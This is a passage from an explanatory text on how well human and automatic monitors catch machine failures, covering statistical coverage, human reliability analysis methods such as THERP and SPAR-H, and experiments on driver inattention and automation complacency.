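The vertical bar means "given that". The radiologist has the final say, so the system fails whenever the radiologist does. The formula also applies to a monitor who can override a machine. If the monitor fails when the machine works, the monitor has made a harmful intervention. The probability that the monitor fails when the machine fails is 1 minus coverage. The right-hand side therefore expresses the earlier count of accidents (missed hazardous situations plus accidents caused by intervening) as probabilities.

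In the example with easy and hard cases, the monitor prevents about 5.9 accidents per 1,000 cases. If the monitor intervened harmfully in more than about 6 of every 1,000 cases that the machine would have handled, the system would be safer without the monitor. An analyst who assumed independence would put that limit at about 10 in 1,000, and could approve a monitor who makes the system more dangerous.

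Strigini and colleagues showed with invented but realistic numbers how the second model can guide design. In their example the software misses 7 per cent of easy cancers and 41 per cent of difficult ones. The radiologist's results depend on whether it has marked the cancer:

| Cancers | Radiologist misses if software marked it | Radiologist misses if software did not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
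| Easy | 14% | 18% | 4 points |
| Difficult | 40% | 90% | 50 points |

When 90 per cent of cancers are easy, the radiologist and software together miss 18.9 per cent of all cancers. If engineers cut the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth, the total falls only to 18.7 per cent, because the radiologist finds most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers, which are a ninth as common, lowers it to 17.1 per cent. Even perfect software would leave 16.6 per cent missed, because the radiologist also misjudges cancers that the software has marked.

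Strigini and colleagues warn against treating the 50-point difference as a measure of how much the radiologist relies on the software. A group labelled "difficult" may itself mix moderately difficult cancers, which the radiologist and the software both usually find, with very difficult ones, which both usually miss. A large difference would then appear even if the radiologist ignored the software completely. In the example with easy and hard cases, the human never sees the machine's output, yet fails on 46 per cent of cases when the machine fails and on about 5 per cent when it works. To show that a machine's mistakes mislead people, researchers have to give people the same case with and without the mistake.

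The mix of cases also affects how far a trial's results apply elsewhere. Fewer than 1 per cent of women in ordinary screening have cancer, so trials of such software include a much higher proportion of cancers to avoid taking too long. If 20 per cent of the cancers in a trial were difficult, the radiologist and software in the example would miss 23.5 per cent of all cancers in the trial, compared with 18.9 per cent in ordinary use. An analyst can correct for this by measuring the miss rates for difficult and other cancers separately, then weighting them by how common each group is in ordinary use. The correction fails if radiologists behave differently when cancers are common, which is one reason to run clinical trials of AI-supported mammography in ordinary screening.

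### Coverage belongs to the pair

Engineers would like to measure a machine and its monitor separately. They could estimate on the road how often the machine creates hazardous situations, estimate the monitor's coverage in a simulator, and multiply the first figure by 1 minus the second. This would take much less testing than waiting for accidents, and when the machine changed they would have to repeat only the first measurement. This method works only if coverage stays the same when the machine changes.

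Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, tested this with a simulated car. A neural network drove the car through a virtual city, and the researchers saved the network at five stages of its training. The monitor was a device, not a person. It tracked objects in front of the car with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and braked if the car came too close to one. It did no learning and stayed the same throughout.

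The researchers combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations of each into 2,400 scenarios, and ran all five versions of the driver on them. Each version first drove without the monitor until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed each run and, if it had ended in a crash, let the monitor brake during the last two seconds. Coverage was the share of crashes the monitor prevented in these replays.

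Training made the driver safer overall, though not at every step. The monitor reduced crashes for every version of the driver. But its coverage was lowest for the fifth version, which was the safest driver, and the whole car was less safe with that version than with the second.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, version 2 → 5 | Coverage, version 2 → 5 | Crashes per km with monitor, version 2 → 5 |
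|---|---|---|---|
| 30 pedestrians, 15 vehicles | 0.50 → 0.29 | 0.76 → 0.57 | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 0.73 → 0.54 | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 0.75 → 0.60 | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 0.74 → 0.60 | 0.192 → 0.220 |

The effect was largest when the number of vehicles was doubled. Without the monitor, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second, but with the monitor it crashed 18 per cent more often. An engineer who measured coverage with the second version and assumed it still held for the fifth would have predicted an average of 0.107 crashes per kilometre across all four traffic levels, but the actual average was 0.174.

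With twice the vehicles, the second version got into 0.69 potential crashes per kilometre, of which the monitor prevented 0.52 and missed 0.17. The fifth version got into 0.51, of which the monitor prevented 0.31 and missed 0.20. Training mostly removed crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway, and crashes that the monitor could not prevent became slightly more common.

If a driver becomes safer in every kind of situation and the monitor stays the same, coverage may fall but the total number of crashes cannot rise. The fifth version must therefore have become worse in some situations or got the car into new ones. Coverage can also rise when the machine improves. In the example with easy and hard cases, removing all the machine's failures on easy cases lowers the human's coverage from 0.54 to 0.50, while cutting its failures on hard cases by a factor of ten raises coverage to 0.73,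 although the human is equally good in both scenarios. Coverage depends on both the machine and the human, so a figure for the monitor alone has no fixed meaning.

The crash rates do not apply to real cars. The simulated car crashed every few kilometres even at its best, which gave the researchers enough crashes to count. The monitor could not cause a crash, because it had no control over the car until two seconds before one. Terrosi and colleagues present the result as proof that the problem can occur, not as an estimate of how often it does. This proof is enough to refute a safety case that assumes the problem cannot occur.

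The change in the mix of dangers also affects human monitors, since it does not depend on the type of monitor. A test driver who reliably catches a car drifting out of its lane will prevent fewer accidents once engineers have fixed the drifting, and the failures that remain may be harder to see and extremely rare. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites data on some large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, leaving the rare ones for a monitor. An independent source of information does not prevent a monitor from losing coverage, since the simulated monitor lost coverage despite having its own sensor.

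Human monitors differ from the lidar device in three ways. They can learn from the failures they see, which could raise their coverage over time. They can also cause accidents by intervening. Finally, their coverage can fall as they come to trust the machine, so an improvement that makes the machine safer in every situation could still make the whole system less safe, which could not happen with an unchanging device.

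### How much data a direct measurement needs

One could avoid all these assumptions by running the machine and its monitor together and counting accidents, but this takes a large number of trips. The best possible result is a test with no accidents. If an accident has probability p per trip, the chance of n trips without one is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when n × p is about 3, so after n trips without an accident, one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the accident probability is below 3/n.

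This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who had done more than 30 operations without seeing a particular complication. A surgeon with 100 operations and no deaths can rule out only a death rate above 3 per cent. Drug companies use the rule for side effects that did not appear in their trials, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

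When accidents are already rare, as they are for airlines, the rule requires a very large number of accident-free flights. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, counted 8 fatal accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025, or about 2 in 10 million. Suppose an airline replaced part of its crew with automation and wanted to show that the fatal accident rate was no higher than this. By the rule of three, it would need 15 million flights without a fatal accident, which is as many as all the world's airlines make in about 20 weeks. Even if the new arrangement were exactly as safe as the old one, 15 million flights would include 3 fatal accidents on average, and the chance of having none would be only 5 per cent.

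A fairer test would compare two groups of flights, one with the change and one without. The number of flights needed in each group is roughly

7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)²

where r₁ and r₂ are the two accident rates. The factor 7.85 corresponds to a common standard in research: an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is none. Starting from 2 fatal accidents in 10 million flights, the formula gives:

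| New rate per 10 million flights | Flights needed in each group | Equivalent in years of world traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (double) | 118 million | 3 |
| 3 (half as high again) | 390 million | 10 |
| 2.5 (a quarter higher) | 1.4 billion | 36 |
| 1 (half) | 235 million | 6 |

The two groups together need twice as much. Even if half the world's flights adopted the change overnight, a doubling of the fatal accident rate would take about six years to detect reliably. Regulators would hopefully act sooner if accidents accumulated, but on weak evidence. At the current rate, the worldwide count in a single year could easily fall anywhere between 3 and 14 by chance alone. A change that raised the rate by a quarter could cause about two extra fatal accidents a year for decades without anyone being able to prove it from the totals.

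Requirements for individual parts of an aircraft are stricter still. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the rule that critical systems on airliners should have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 1 in 10 chance of such a failure within 30 years. To find out what testing can prove, they consider an observer who starts with no opinion about a system's reliability and then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing. For this observer, the probability that the system will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t).

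After 1,000 hours without a failure, the observer should therefore put the probability of another 1,000 at one half, and of another 10,000 at only 1 in 11. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the system must already have run for a billion without failing, or about 114,000 years. An observer who starts with a strong belief that the system is safe can reach the same confidence sooner, but most of it then comes from that belief rather than from the test. Past success with the same method provides less support than one might hope. If a company's way of building such systems had worked all ten times before, the estimated chance of it working the next time would be 11 in 12.

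Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, reached similar figures by another method. They calculated how long a test would have to run before the first failure of a system that should have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Testing a single copy would take more than a million years on average, and testing ten thousand copies at once would take 114 years.

They also showed why testing cannot justify simply multiplying failure rates for very safe systems. Suppose two separately written programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they are independent, they fail together about once in 10 billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A tester who ran them for 100 years would most likely see no joint failure, and might conclude that they were independent and therefore a thousand times safer as a pair than they are. The same problem remains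 if a human monitor replaces one of the programs, because someone still has to observe joint failures to find out how common they are.

Human failures are frequent enough to study if researchers stage the machine's failures. If the monitor in the example misses 46 per cent of the machine's failures, 400 staged failures would measure this to within about 5 percentage points. Researchers could then multiply the result by the machine's failure rate to estimate how often both fail. This takes hundreds of trials instead of millions, but it brings back the problem of the mix, because staged failures have to be as hard to notice as real ones.

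Careful statistics on the monitors and the machine separately do not remove that problem. Suppose monitors catch all 300 staged failures, and the machine runs for 30,000 hours without creating a hazardous situation. The rule of three puts the monitors' miss rate below 1 per cent and the machine's rate of hazardous situations below 1 in 10,000 hours. Multiplying these limits gives one accident in a million hours. As *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out, combining such limits compounds their pessimism, because the two rates are unlikely both to be as high as their limits. But if the staged failures were easier to notice than the machine's real ones, the result could be far too optimistic. The 1 per cent limit would be the same however easy the staged failures were, provided the monitors caught all 300.

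## How risk analyses put a number on the operator

Engineers who design nuclear plants, chemical works or cars have included people in their risk calculations for decades, even though they cannot wait for millions of accident-free trips and seldom have hundreds of staged failures to learn from. They usually use a human error probability, the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task when it is required. This probability determines the person's safety credit, the reduction in risk that the analysis may claim for what they do.

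### From a task to a probability

These estimates come from human reliability analysis. Its best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann set out in the *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications* (1983). An analyst splits a job into small steps, such as reading a meter and closing a valve, and looks up a base error probability for each step in the handbook's tables. Misreading a digital display, for instance, has a base probability of 0.001. The analyst then combines the probabilities in a tree of successes and failures.

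THERP takes a lot of training and time. Idaho National Laboratory developed a simpler method, SPAR-H, for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and guidance from the NRC divides it into five steps:

1. Decide whether the task is diagnosis (working out what is wrong), action (doing something about it) or both. Diagnosis has a base error probability of 0.01 and action 0.001.
2. Rate eight factors that affect performance, such as time and stress.
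3. Multiply the base probability by the number attached to each rating.
4. Raise the result if an earlier failure makes this one more likely.
5. Check that the result is not below a set minimum.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, list the multipliers. For diagnosis they are:

| Factor | Raises the error probability | Lowers it |
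|---|---|---|
| Available time | Barely adequate ×10; inadequate: certain failure | Extra ×0.1; expansive ×0.01 |
| Stress | High ×2; extreme ×5 | – |
| Complexity | Moderate ×2; high ×5 | Obvious diagnosis ×0.1 |
| Experience and training | Low ×10 | High ×0.5 |
| Procedures | Poor ×5; incomplete ×20; none ×50 | Organised by symptom ×0.5 |
| Displays and controls | Poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 | Good ×0.5 |
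| Fitness for duty | Degraded ×5; unfit: certain failure | – |
| Work processes | Poor ×2 | Good ×0.8 |

If an operator is under high stress and has barely enough time to work out which pipe is leaking, the estimated probability of a wrong diagnosis is 0.01 × 10 × 2, or 0.2. Closing the right valve is an action, and if only stress affects it, its estimated error probability is 0.001 × 2, or 0.002. The total is about 0.2, so the operator would be expected to fail about one time in five, nearly always because of a wrong diagnosis.

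If the displays are also poor, the diagnosis figure becomes 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is too large to be a probability. SPAR-H therefore has a correction for cases with three or more unfavourable factors. With base probability b and combined multiplier M, the corrected probability is b × M / (b × (M − 1) + 1), which here gives 0.67.

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, also multiplies a base value by factors, but the analyst decides how much of each factor's maximum effect applies. Shortage of time can multiply the error probability by up to 11. An analyst who thinks 40 per cent of that effect is present multiplies by 5 (1 + 0.4 × 10), while a colleague who thinks 80 per cent is present multiplies by 9. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) warns in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* that such techniques need experts to apply them and are open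 to user error.

### Where the multipliers come from

Most of the SPAR-H multipliers come from THERP, which the developers often had to apply to conditions it doesn't cover. THERP has no general factor for complexity, so they used its figures for simultaneous alarms. They gave a "moderately complex" task the error probability of answering four alarms at once, and a "highly complex" task that of answering six. They found no figures for teamwork. In 1995 they gave poor teamwork a multiplier of 10, reasoning that it was probably about as bad as poor training. By 2005 the category had become "work processes" and the multiplier for diagnosis had dropped to 2, in line with HEART. Over the same period the multiplier for having no procedures rose from 10 to 50.

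Expert judgement also supplied most of the multipliers below 1. Boring and Blackman acknowledge this and add that the factors may not act independently or multiply as the method prescribes. Data are scarcest for extreme stress, because inducing it in an experiment is difficult and unethical. The chance of a wrong diagnosis under extreme stress is set at 0.25 in THERP and 0.05 in SPAR-H.

The time multipliers have a clearer origin, in a THERP table for control rooms. The table gives the probability that a crew will fail to diagnose an abnormal event as 1 with one minute available, 0.1 with 20 minutes, 0.01 with 30 minutes, 0.001 with an hour and 0.0001 with a day. An increase from 20 to 30 minutes therefore cuts the estimated error probability by a factor of ten, so the result is very sensitive to how long the analyst thinks everything other than diagnosis takes.

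### When one failure makes the next more likely

A plant may have a second person check the first, but both may make the same mistake. THERP accounts for this with five levels of dependence. The analyst chooses one based on, for example, how close together the tasks are in time and place. If k is the second person's base error probability, the formulas below give the probability that this person fails once the first has failed. The last two columns assume a base error probability of 0.01 for both people.

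| Dependence | Formula | Second fails if first has failed | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k) / 20 | 0.06 | 0.0006 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k) / 7 | 0.15 | 0.0015 |
| High | (1 + k) / 2 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

All five are versions of one formula, d + (1 − d) × k, where d is 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 or 1. One can read d as the chance that whatever defeated the first person automatically defeats the second. At high dependence (d = 1/2), replacing the second person with someone ten times as reliable (k = 0.001 instead of 0.01) reduces the second person's chance of failure only from 0.505 to 0.5005. Even at low dependence (d = 1/20), no checker can catch more than 95 per cent of the first person's failures.

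The scale starts at zero, so unlike the covariance formula it cannot represent a partner who is strongest where the first person is weak. It is also coarse. The monitor in the earlier example of easy and hard cases, who failed on 6 per cent of all cases but on 46 per cent of those where the machine failed, would have a d of 0.43. An analyst who chose "moderate" instead of "high" for that monitor would underestimate by more than half how often the monitor and the machine both fail.

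Swain and Guttmann had no documented basis for 1/20, 1/7 and 1/2, and recommended revising them when data became available. Yang and Park (2026) observe in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that analysts have used these values unchanged for over forty years. Yang and Park estimated d from the errors of student operators who raised the power of a simulated reactor from 2 to 50 per cent. They used students because professionals rarely made mistakes on the simplified simulator.

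For eight pairs of steps, the estimates of d ranged from 0.2 to 1. This suggests that "low" dependence may be too optimistic for steps of this kind, but each estimate rests on only one or two students who failed both steps. Yang and Park also had to assume a base error probability, and used SPAR-H's 0.001 for actions. For one pair this gave a d of 0.53, but the students failed the second step a third of the time overall, and using that rate as the base would give a d of 0.3. The right base is probably between the two, because the overall failure rate already includes some dependence. Yang and Park call their results preliminary and are collecting more data.

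### Credit for answering an alarm

Chemical companies often use a coarser calculation called layer-of-protection analysis. An analyst estimates how often something goes wrong and divides by a factor for each independent safeguard. Suppose the controller that keeps a tank from overfilling fails once in 10 years. An alarm with an operator to answer it reduces the risk by a factor of 10, and an automatic shut-off valve reduces it by a factor of 100. The tank should then overflow once in 10,000 years.

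Risk analyses usually credit the operator with reducing risk by at most a factor of 10. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) classifies an alarm function credited with a larger reduction as a safety instrumented system, the same category as an automatic shutdown. Systems in this category have to meet a demanding technical standard. The standard allows an operator to be part of such a system, but HSE's guidance does not specify how reliable that operator should be.

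The factor of 10 is equivalent to a coverage of 0.9 for that one hazard, and it applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether companies do enough to achieve it. The instrument must work, the alarm must not be disabled or suppressed, and the operator must know what to do and do it correctly. If the equipment works 97 per cent of the time, the operator has to succeed 93 per cent of the time for the chain to reach 90 per cent. The alarm must also be independent of the original fault. If it takes its reading from the controller's broken level sensor, it will not sound, and the operator will provide no protection.

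Companies differ widely in how much risk reduction they credit to alarms. According to *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), some allowed none and others a factor of up to 100. Two companies could therefore estimate that the same tank would overflow once in 1,000 years or once in 100,000 years. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection* attributes the difficulty to the inherent unreliability of human behaviour.

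The limit of 10 is best understood as a convention that keeps companies from relying too heavily on people. It also fits an approver better than a monitor, because the operator waits for an alarm.

Nuclear designers also limit the credit they give operators according to how much time the operators have to act. Boring and Blackman describe a 30-minute rule, which they trace to a 1980 International Atomic Energy Agency publication. Under this rule, operators should generally have at least 30 minutes before the plant depends on their action, and automatic equipment should handle anything more urgent. The supervisor of a robotaxi may have two seconds. Braking for a truck is much simpler than diagnosing a reactor fault, so the nuclear figures do not apply to it, but they give little reason for confidence in anyone who has to understand an unfamiliar failure before acting.

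### Credit for the driver

Car makers give the driver credit in a different form. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has engineers rate each possible malfunction for severity, for how often the car is in a situation where it would be dangerous, and for controllability. The controllability rating depends on how many drivers or other road users could usually avoid harm. Together the ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, which specifies how rigorously the manufacturer must develop the system. For a potentially fatal malfunction in an everyday driving situation, the levels are:

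| Controllability class | Share who could avoid harm | Integrity level |
|---|---|---|
| C1, simply controllable | 99 per cent or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90 to 99 per cent | C |
| C3, difficult to control | Less than 90 per cent | D |

The percentages are usually not measured. *Conceptualising Automated Driving Shared Control Hazard Causes* (Monkhouse, 2022) explains that the rating often rests on the judgement of engineers who know the system and have experience of vehicle handling. Proving a C1 rating by experiment would be expensive. A manufacturer would have to test about 300 drivers, and all of them would have to cope with the fault, for it to be 95 per cent confident that at least 99 per cent of drivers can (the rule of three).

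Monkhouse considers expert judgement workable for conventional cars, because the industry is mature and the way people control a car has barely changed in a century. If the engine makes the car accelerate slightly more than the driver wants, the driver eases off the pedal or brakes. Engineers can set a limit, for example that unwanted acceleration must not exceed 1.5 metres per second squared for longer than a second, and design the car to meet it. But this approach assumes that drivers are always in control and aware of their surroundings, and that a faulty system can usually switch itself off safely and leave the driver to manage without it.

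Automation undermines these assumptions even when someone is sitting at the wheel. Monkhouse gives the example of lane-keeping assistance, which steers the car back when it strays. A driver who needs this help has probably lost track of the situation, and so is badly placed to take over if the system fails. Experiments can measure how long drivers take to regain control, but an engineer who copies a rating from a car without the feature assumes the answer without testing it.

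Koopman objects to carrying controllability ratings over from driven cars because they assume a driver who may no longer be there. A manufacturer might have rated a steering fault C1 because nearly every driver could correct it. If the manufacturer puts the same part into a robotaxi with an empty driver's seat, nobody can correct the fault, so the rating should be C3 and the required integrity level rises from B to D. The part is as reliable as before, but the car has lost the driver as a safeguard. Koopman's objection is clearly right for a car with no driver, but it is harder to apply to a supervised one, where the right rating depends on how attentive the supervisor is.

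Monkhouse proposes analysing the shared task directly. Her method adapts STPA, a hazard analysis technique for finding unsafe commands and interactions as well as broken parts. The analyst first lists the hazards and divides the driving tasks between the driver and the automation, then draws a diagram of who controls what and with what information. The analyst then searches for unsafe control actions, such as a command that comes too late, and works out how they could arise, including through a misunderstanding between driver and car.

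The method also changes how engineers describe hazards. "Acceleration beyond what the driver demanded" means little if no driver is demanding acceleration, so Monkhouse prefers hazards that an outsider could observe, such as following another car too closely. She tried the method on several automated driving features and calls it a proof of concept. Engineers can use it to find out whether a safety case depends on a driver noticing something they cannot see, but not to estimate how often the driver would fail.

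### Testing the estimates against real crews

The largest test of human reliability analysis took place in a full simulator of a nuclear control room at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The NRC's *International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) compared the performance of 14 licensed crews with the predictions of 13 teams of analysts, whose methods included THERP, SPAR-H and HEART. The crews did not know what would go wrong, and the staff who analysed their performance had not seen the predictions.

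There were two kinds of accident, each in a simple and a complex version. In one, a tube burst in a steam generator, where water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Crews had to find and isolate the damaged generator. All 14 did so in the simple version, but 7 failed in the complex version, where the radiation readings that normally reveal the leak were missing.

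The analysts disagreed about the same tasks, even though all had received detailed descriptions. Even without the highest and lowest estimate for each task, the predictions differed by a factor of up to 100 for the burst tube and about 10 for the other accident. No method consistently gave estimates that were too high or too low, so a regulator could not correct for the differences by adjusting one method's results up or down. Taken together, the predictions ranked the hardest tasks roughly in the right order.

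Many analyses were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. Every crew failed one of these tasks, but a team using ASEP, a simplified version of THERP, had estimated the probability of error at 0.025. The team had assumed that crews would understand the situation once they had begun the right procedure, so it counted only errors in carrying out the steps. ASEP's developer had claimed that the method would generally give cautious estimates.

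The experiment provided little evidence about easy tasks. If none of 14 crews fails, the true error probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.0001 to 0.13, so almost any prediction fits. The study therefore tested the methods on tasks where failure is common, and could not validate the values around 0.001 that many risk analyses depend on.

The second accident was a loss of the water supply to the steam generators. Crews had to cool the reactor by releasing hot water from it and pumping in cold water, ideally before the generators boiled dry. In the complex version, two of the three level readings were faulty, and 7 of 10 crews missed this first deadline. All seven then acted in time to prevent damage to the core. Most analysts had used THERP's dependence levels and expected crews that missed the first deadline to be much more likely to miss the second.

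At high dependence, each of the seven crews would have had at least an even chance of failing again, and the chance of all seven succeeding would have been below 1 per cent. The result is good evidence against high dependence in this situation, but weaker evidence against moderate dependence, because seven crews could easily have no failures if the true probability were 0.15. The crews had time between the two deadlines and received new information from the plant. The NRC has since developed a model, published in 2021, based on how the first failure changes the circumstances of the next action. THERP's levels depend more on fixed features, such as whether the same crew performs both tasks.

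At Halden almost every method had only one team, so a bad prediction could have been the fault of the method or the team. *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014) describes a follow-up in which nine teams predicted how four American crews would perform on a training simulator, with at least two teams using each of the main methods. Predictions from teams using the same method were mostly within a factor of 10 of each other, and SPAR-H was the least consistent method. Many teams again underestimated the difficulty of the hardest task, which all four crews failed.

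Much of the variation came from judgments the methods leave to the analyst, such as how long a step takes, which factors matter, and whether the crew will notice and correct its own mistake. Analyzing the situation in more detail did not necessarily produce better estimates, because analysts often had no clear way to turn what they learned into a probability. The analysts had visited the plant, and some had taken part in the Halden study, so they may have agreed more closely than analysts would in ordinary practice.

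### What the calculation leaves out

An analyst can use a completed risk analysis to calculate how much the operator contributes to safety. The analyst sets the operator's error probability to 1, as if nobody were there, and compares the new result with the original. In the tank example, an overflow would happen once in 1,000 years without an operator and once in 10,000 years with one. The operator therefore prevents 0.0009 overflows a year, compared with a plant that has the same shut-off valve but nobody to answer the alarm.

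This figure covers only the tasks on the analyst's list. Human reliability analysis begins by defining a failure, such as not closing a valve within 20 minutes, so the best result an operator can have is no failures. If an operator smells gas on the way to lunch and stops a leak that no alarm had detected, the calculation omits this contribution because the leak was not on the list. Favourable multipliers do not correct the omission, since they only lower the estimated chance of failure at tasks already listed.

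The omission is sensible because nobody can estimate the probability of an action that nobody has thought of, and a company should not get permission to run a dangerous plant on the grounds that its staff might improvise. But a rule prudent for approving a plant can mislead someone deciding whether to remove the operators. The Halden crews followed the same written procedures in noticeably different ways, which affected whether they succeeded. Most methods, however, assume that well-trained crews behave much alike. Researchers who want to count improvised rescues have to study what people do on days when nothing goes wrong, an approach known as Safety-II.

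Most analyses also include little about harmful interventions, such as an operator who misreads the situation and shuts off a pump that was keeping the plant safe. Leaving these out makes people look more useful than they are, while leaving out rescues has the opposite effect. An analyst who omits both cannot tell from the calculation whether 0.0009 is too low or too high.

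## Experiments on people who watch automation

Risk analysts mostly estimate how often an operator will fail, but psychologists have measured it by giving people an automated system to watch, making the system fail and recording how they respond. These experiments also help explain why a monitor's coverage can fall as the automation gets better.

Much of this research goes back to *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed automated process plants and aircraft. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and automate as much of the job as they can. They leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, and have them watch the machine and take over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both watching and taking over.

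Taking over from a machine requires practice. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few well-judged actions, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. These skills fade with disuse, so an expert who has spent years watching a machine may perform like a beginner when it fails. The situation will probably also be unusual and so demand more skill than normal operation. A monitor who has to act within seconds also has no time to catch up on what has been happening. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled plants by hand might arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process.

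Monitoring is also hard because companies install computers that decide faster than people and take more into account, so nobody can check each decision in time. The monitor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called an impossible task. "Impossible" is too strong for driving, where anyone can see that a car is heading for a parked truck without knowing how it chose its path. It fits a chemical plant better, because automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

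Bainbridge's paper was mainly an argument, but later experiments show where monitors go wrong. They may not be looking, may look without noticing the problem, may notice it without understanding that they have to act, or may act too late. Even if 95 per cent of the monitors who reach each of these four stages get through it, only 81 per cent (0.95⁴) prevent the accident.

### Looking

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move round a dial in regular steps and report the rare jumps of two steps. They missed more jumps as the session went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Bainbridge cited Mackworth's work for her claim that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. Researchers have since found similar declines in people who monitor computer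 networks for intrusions, operate partly automated trains or supervise industrial processes.

People can also stop watching a car that steers itself within half an hour. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 Volvo employees on a test track. A specially equipped car followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h. In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers to supervise the car but gave them no reminders. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight. In the longest lapse, a driver gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds. Another driver was asleep when the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary dummy car. The test car braked by itself in this experiment, so nobody hit the dummy car.

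The researchers had banned phones, so boredom and trust in the car were apparently enough to cause the inattention. Other studies have found less of it. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings as mixed, both on how much drivers look away and on whether supervising a car takes less mental effort than driving it.

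### Noticing

Monitors who have other work to do may miss failures even when the machine fails often. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave 40 people a simple flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand, while a computer checked a set of gauges for faults. The computer missed some faults, and the participants had to catch those.

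The group's earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992), gives the details for 24 participants. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. If the computer detected a fault, a red light came on and the computer corrected it. If the computer missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to see that a pointer had shifted and press a key. For some participants the computer caught the same number of faults throughout, either 14 of the 16 or 9. For the others it alternated between 14 and 9 every ten minutes.

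The participants whose computer alternated were soon catching more than 80 per cent of the faults it missed. Those whose computer was constant caught far fewer, and the gap was substantial after about 20 minutes. The computer detected no faults in the last 20 minutes of the experiment, and the second group then improved but never caught up with the first.

This is automation complacency, in which people check a system less because it has usually been right. But participants whose computer missed 7 of every 16 faults did no better than those whose computer missed only 2. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people form an opinion of a machine early on and stop revising it if the machine's behaviour never changes. They may be right, but the experiment had only 24 people divided among four conditions, so it could easily have failed to detect a real difference between people using good and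 poor automation.

Participants detected failures very efficiently when checking the gauges was their only task, whether or not the computer's reliability varied. Bainbridge's view that people cannot monitor for unlikely faults therefore looks too pessimistic, at least for 30-minute sessions in which faults are fairly common. The result also suggests that companies should be wary of giving monitors other work to fill quiet periods.

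### Understanding

A monitor can look straight at a hazard and still not realise that they have to deal with it. In the second and third experiments by Victor and colleagues, the test car did not brake or steer to avoid an obstacle, which was either a full garbage bag or a dummy car. The car in front swerved around the obstacle when the test car was about three seconds away from it. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28 per cent) hit the obstacle.

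| What the drivers received | Drivers | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions, reminders to watch the road | 16 | 5 (31%) |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road | 30 | 7 (23%) |
| Classroom training, reminders to watch the road and hold the wheel | 30 | 9 (30%) |

The differences between the groups could be due to chance. The training had explained that the car would not detect objects on the road. Seven of the nine drivers who crashed in the last group had their hands on the wheel. Most of the trained drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver in the second experiment was about to steer but held back, thinking the car would go round the bag.

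On a seven-point scale, the drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not. But they gave these ratings after the event, and those who crashed may have cited trust partly to explain why they had done nothing. Inattention also played some part. In the third experiment, 38 per cent of those who crashed had looked away during the last five seconds, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle.

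The required action was simple and every driver knew how to brake and steer, but only 72 per cent avoided the obstacle. Car makers would class this situation as "difficult to control".

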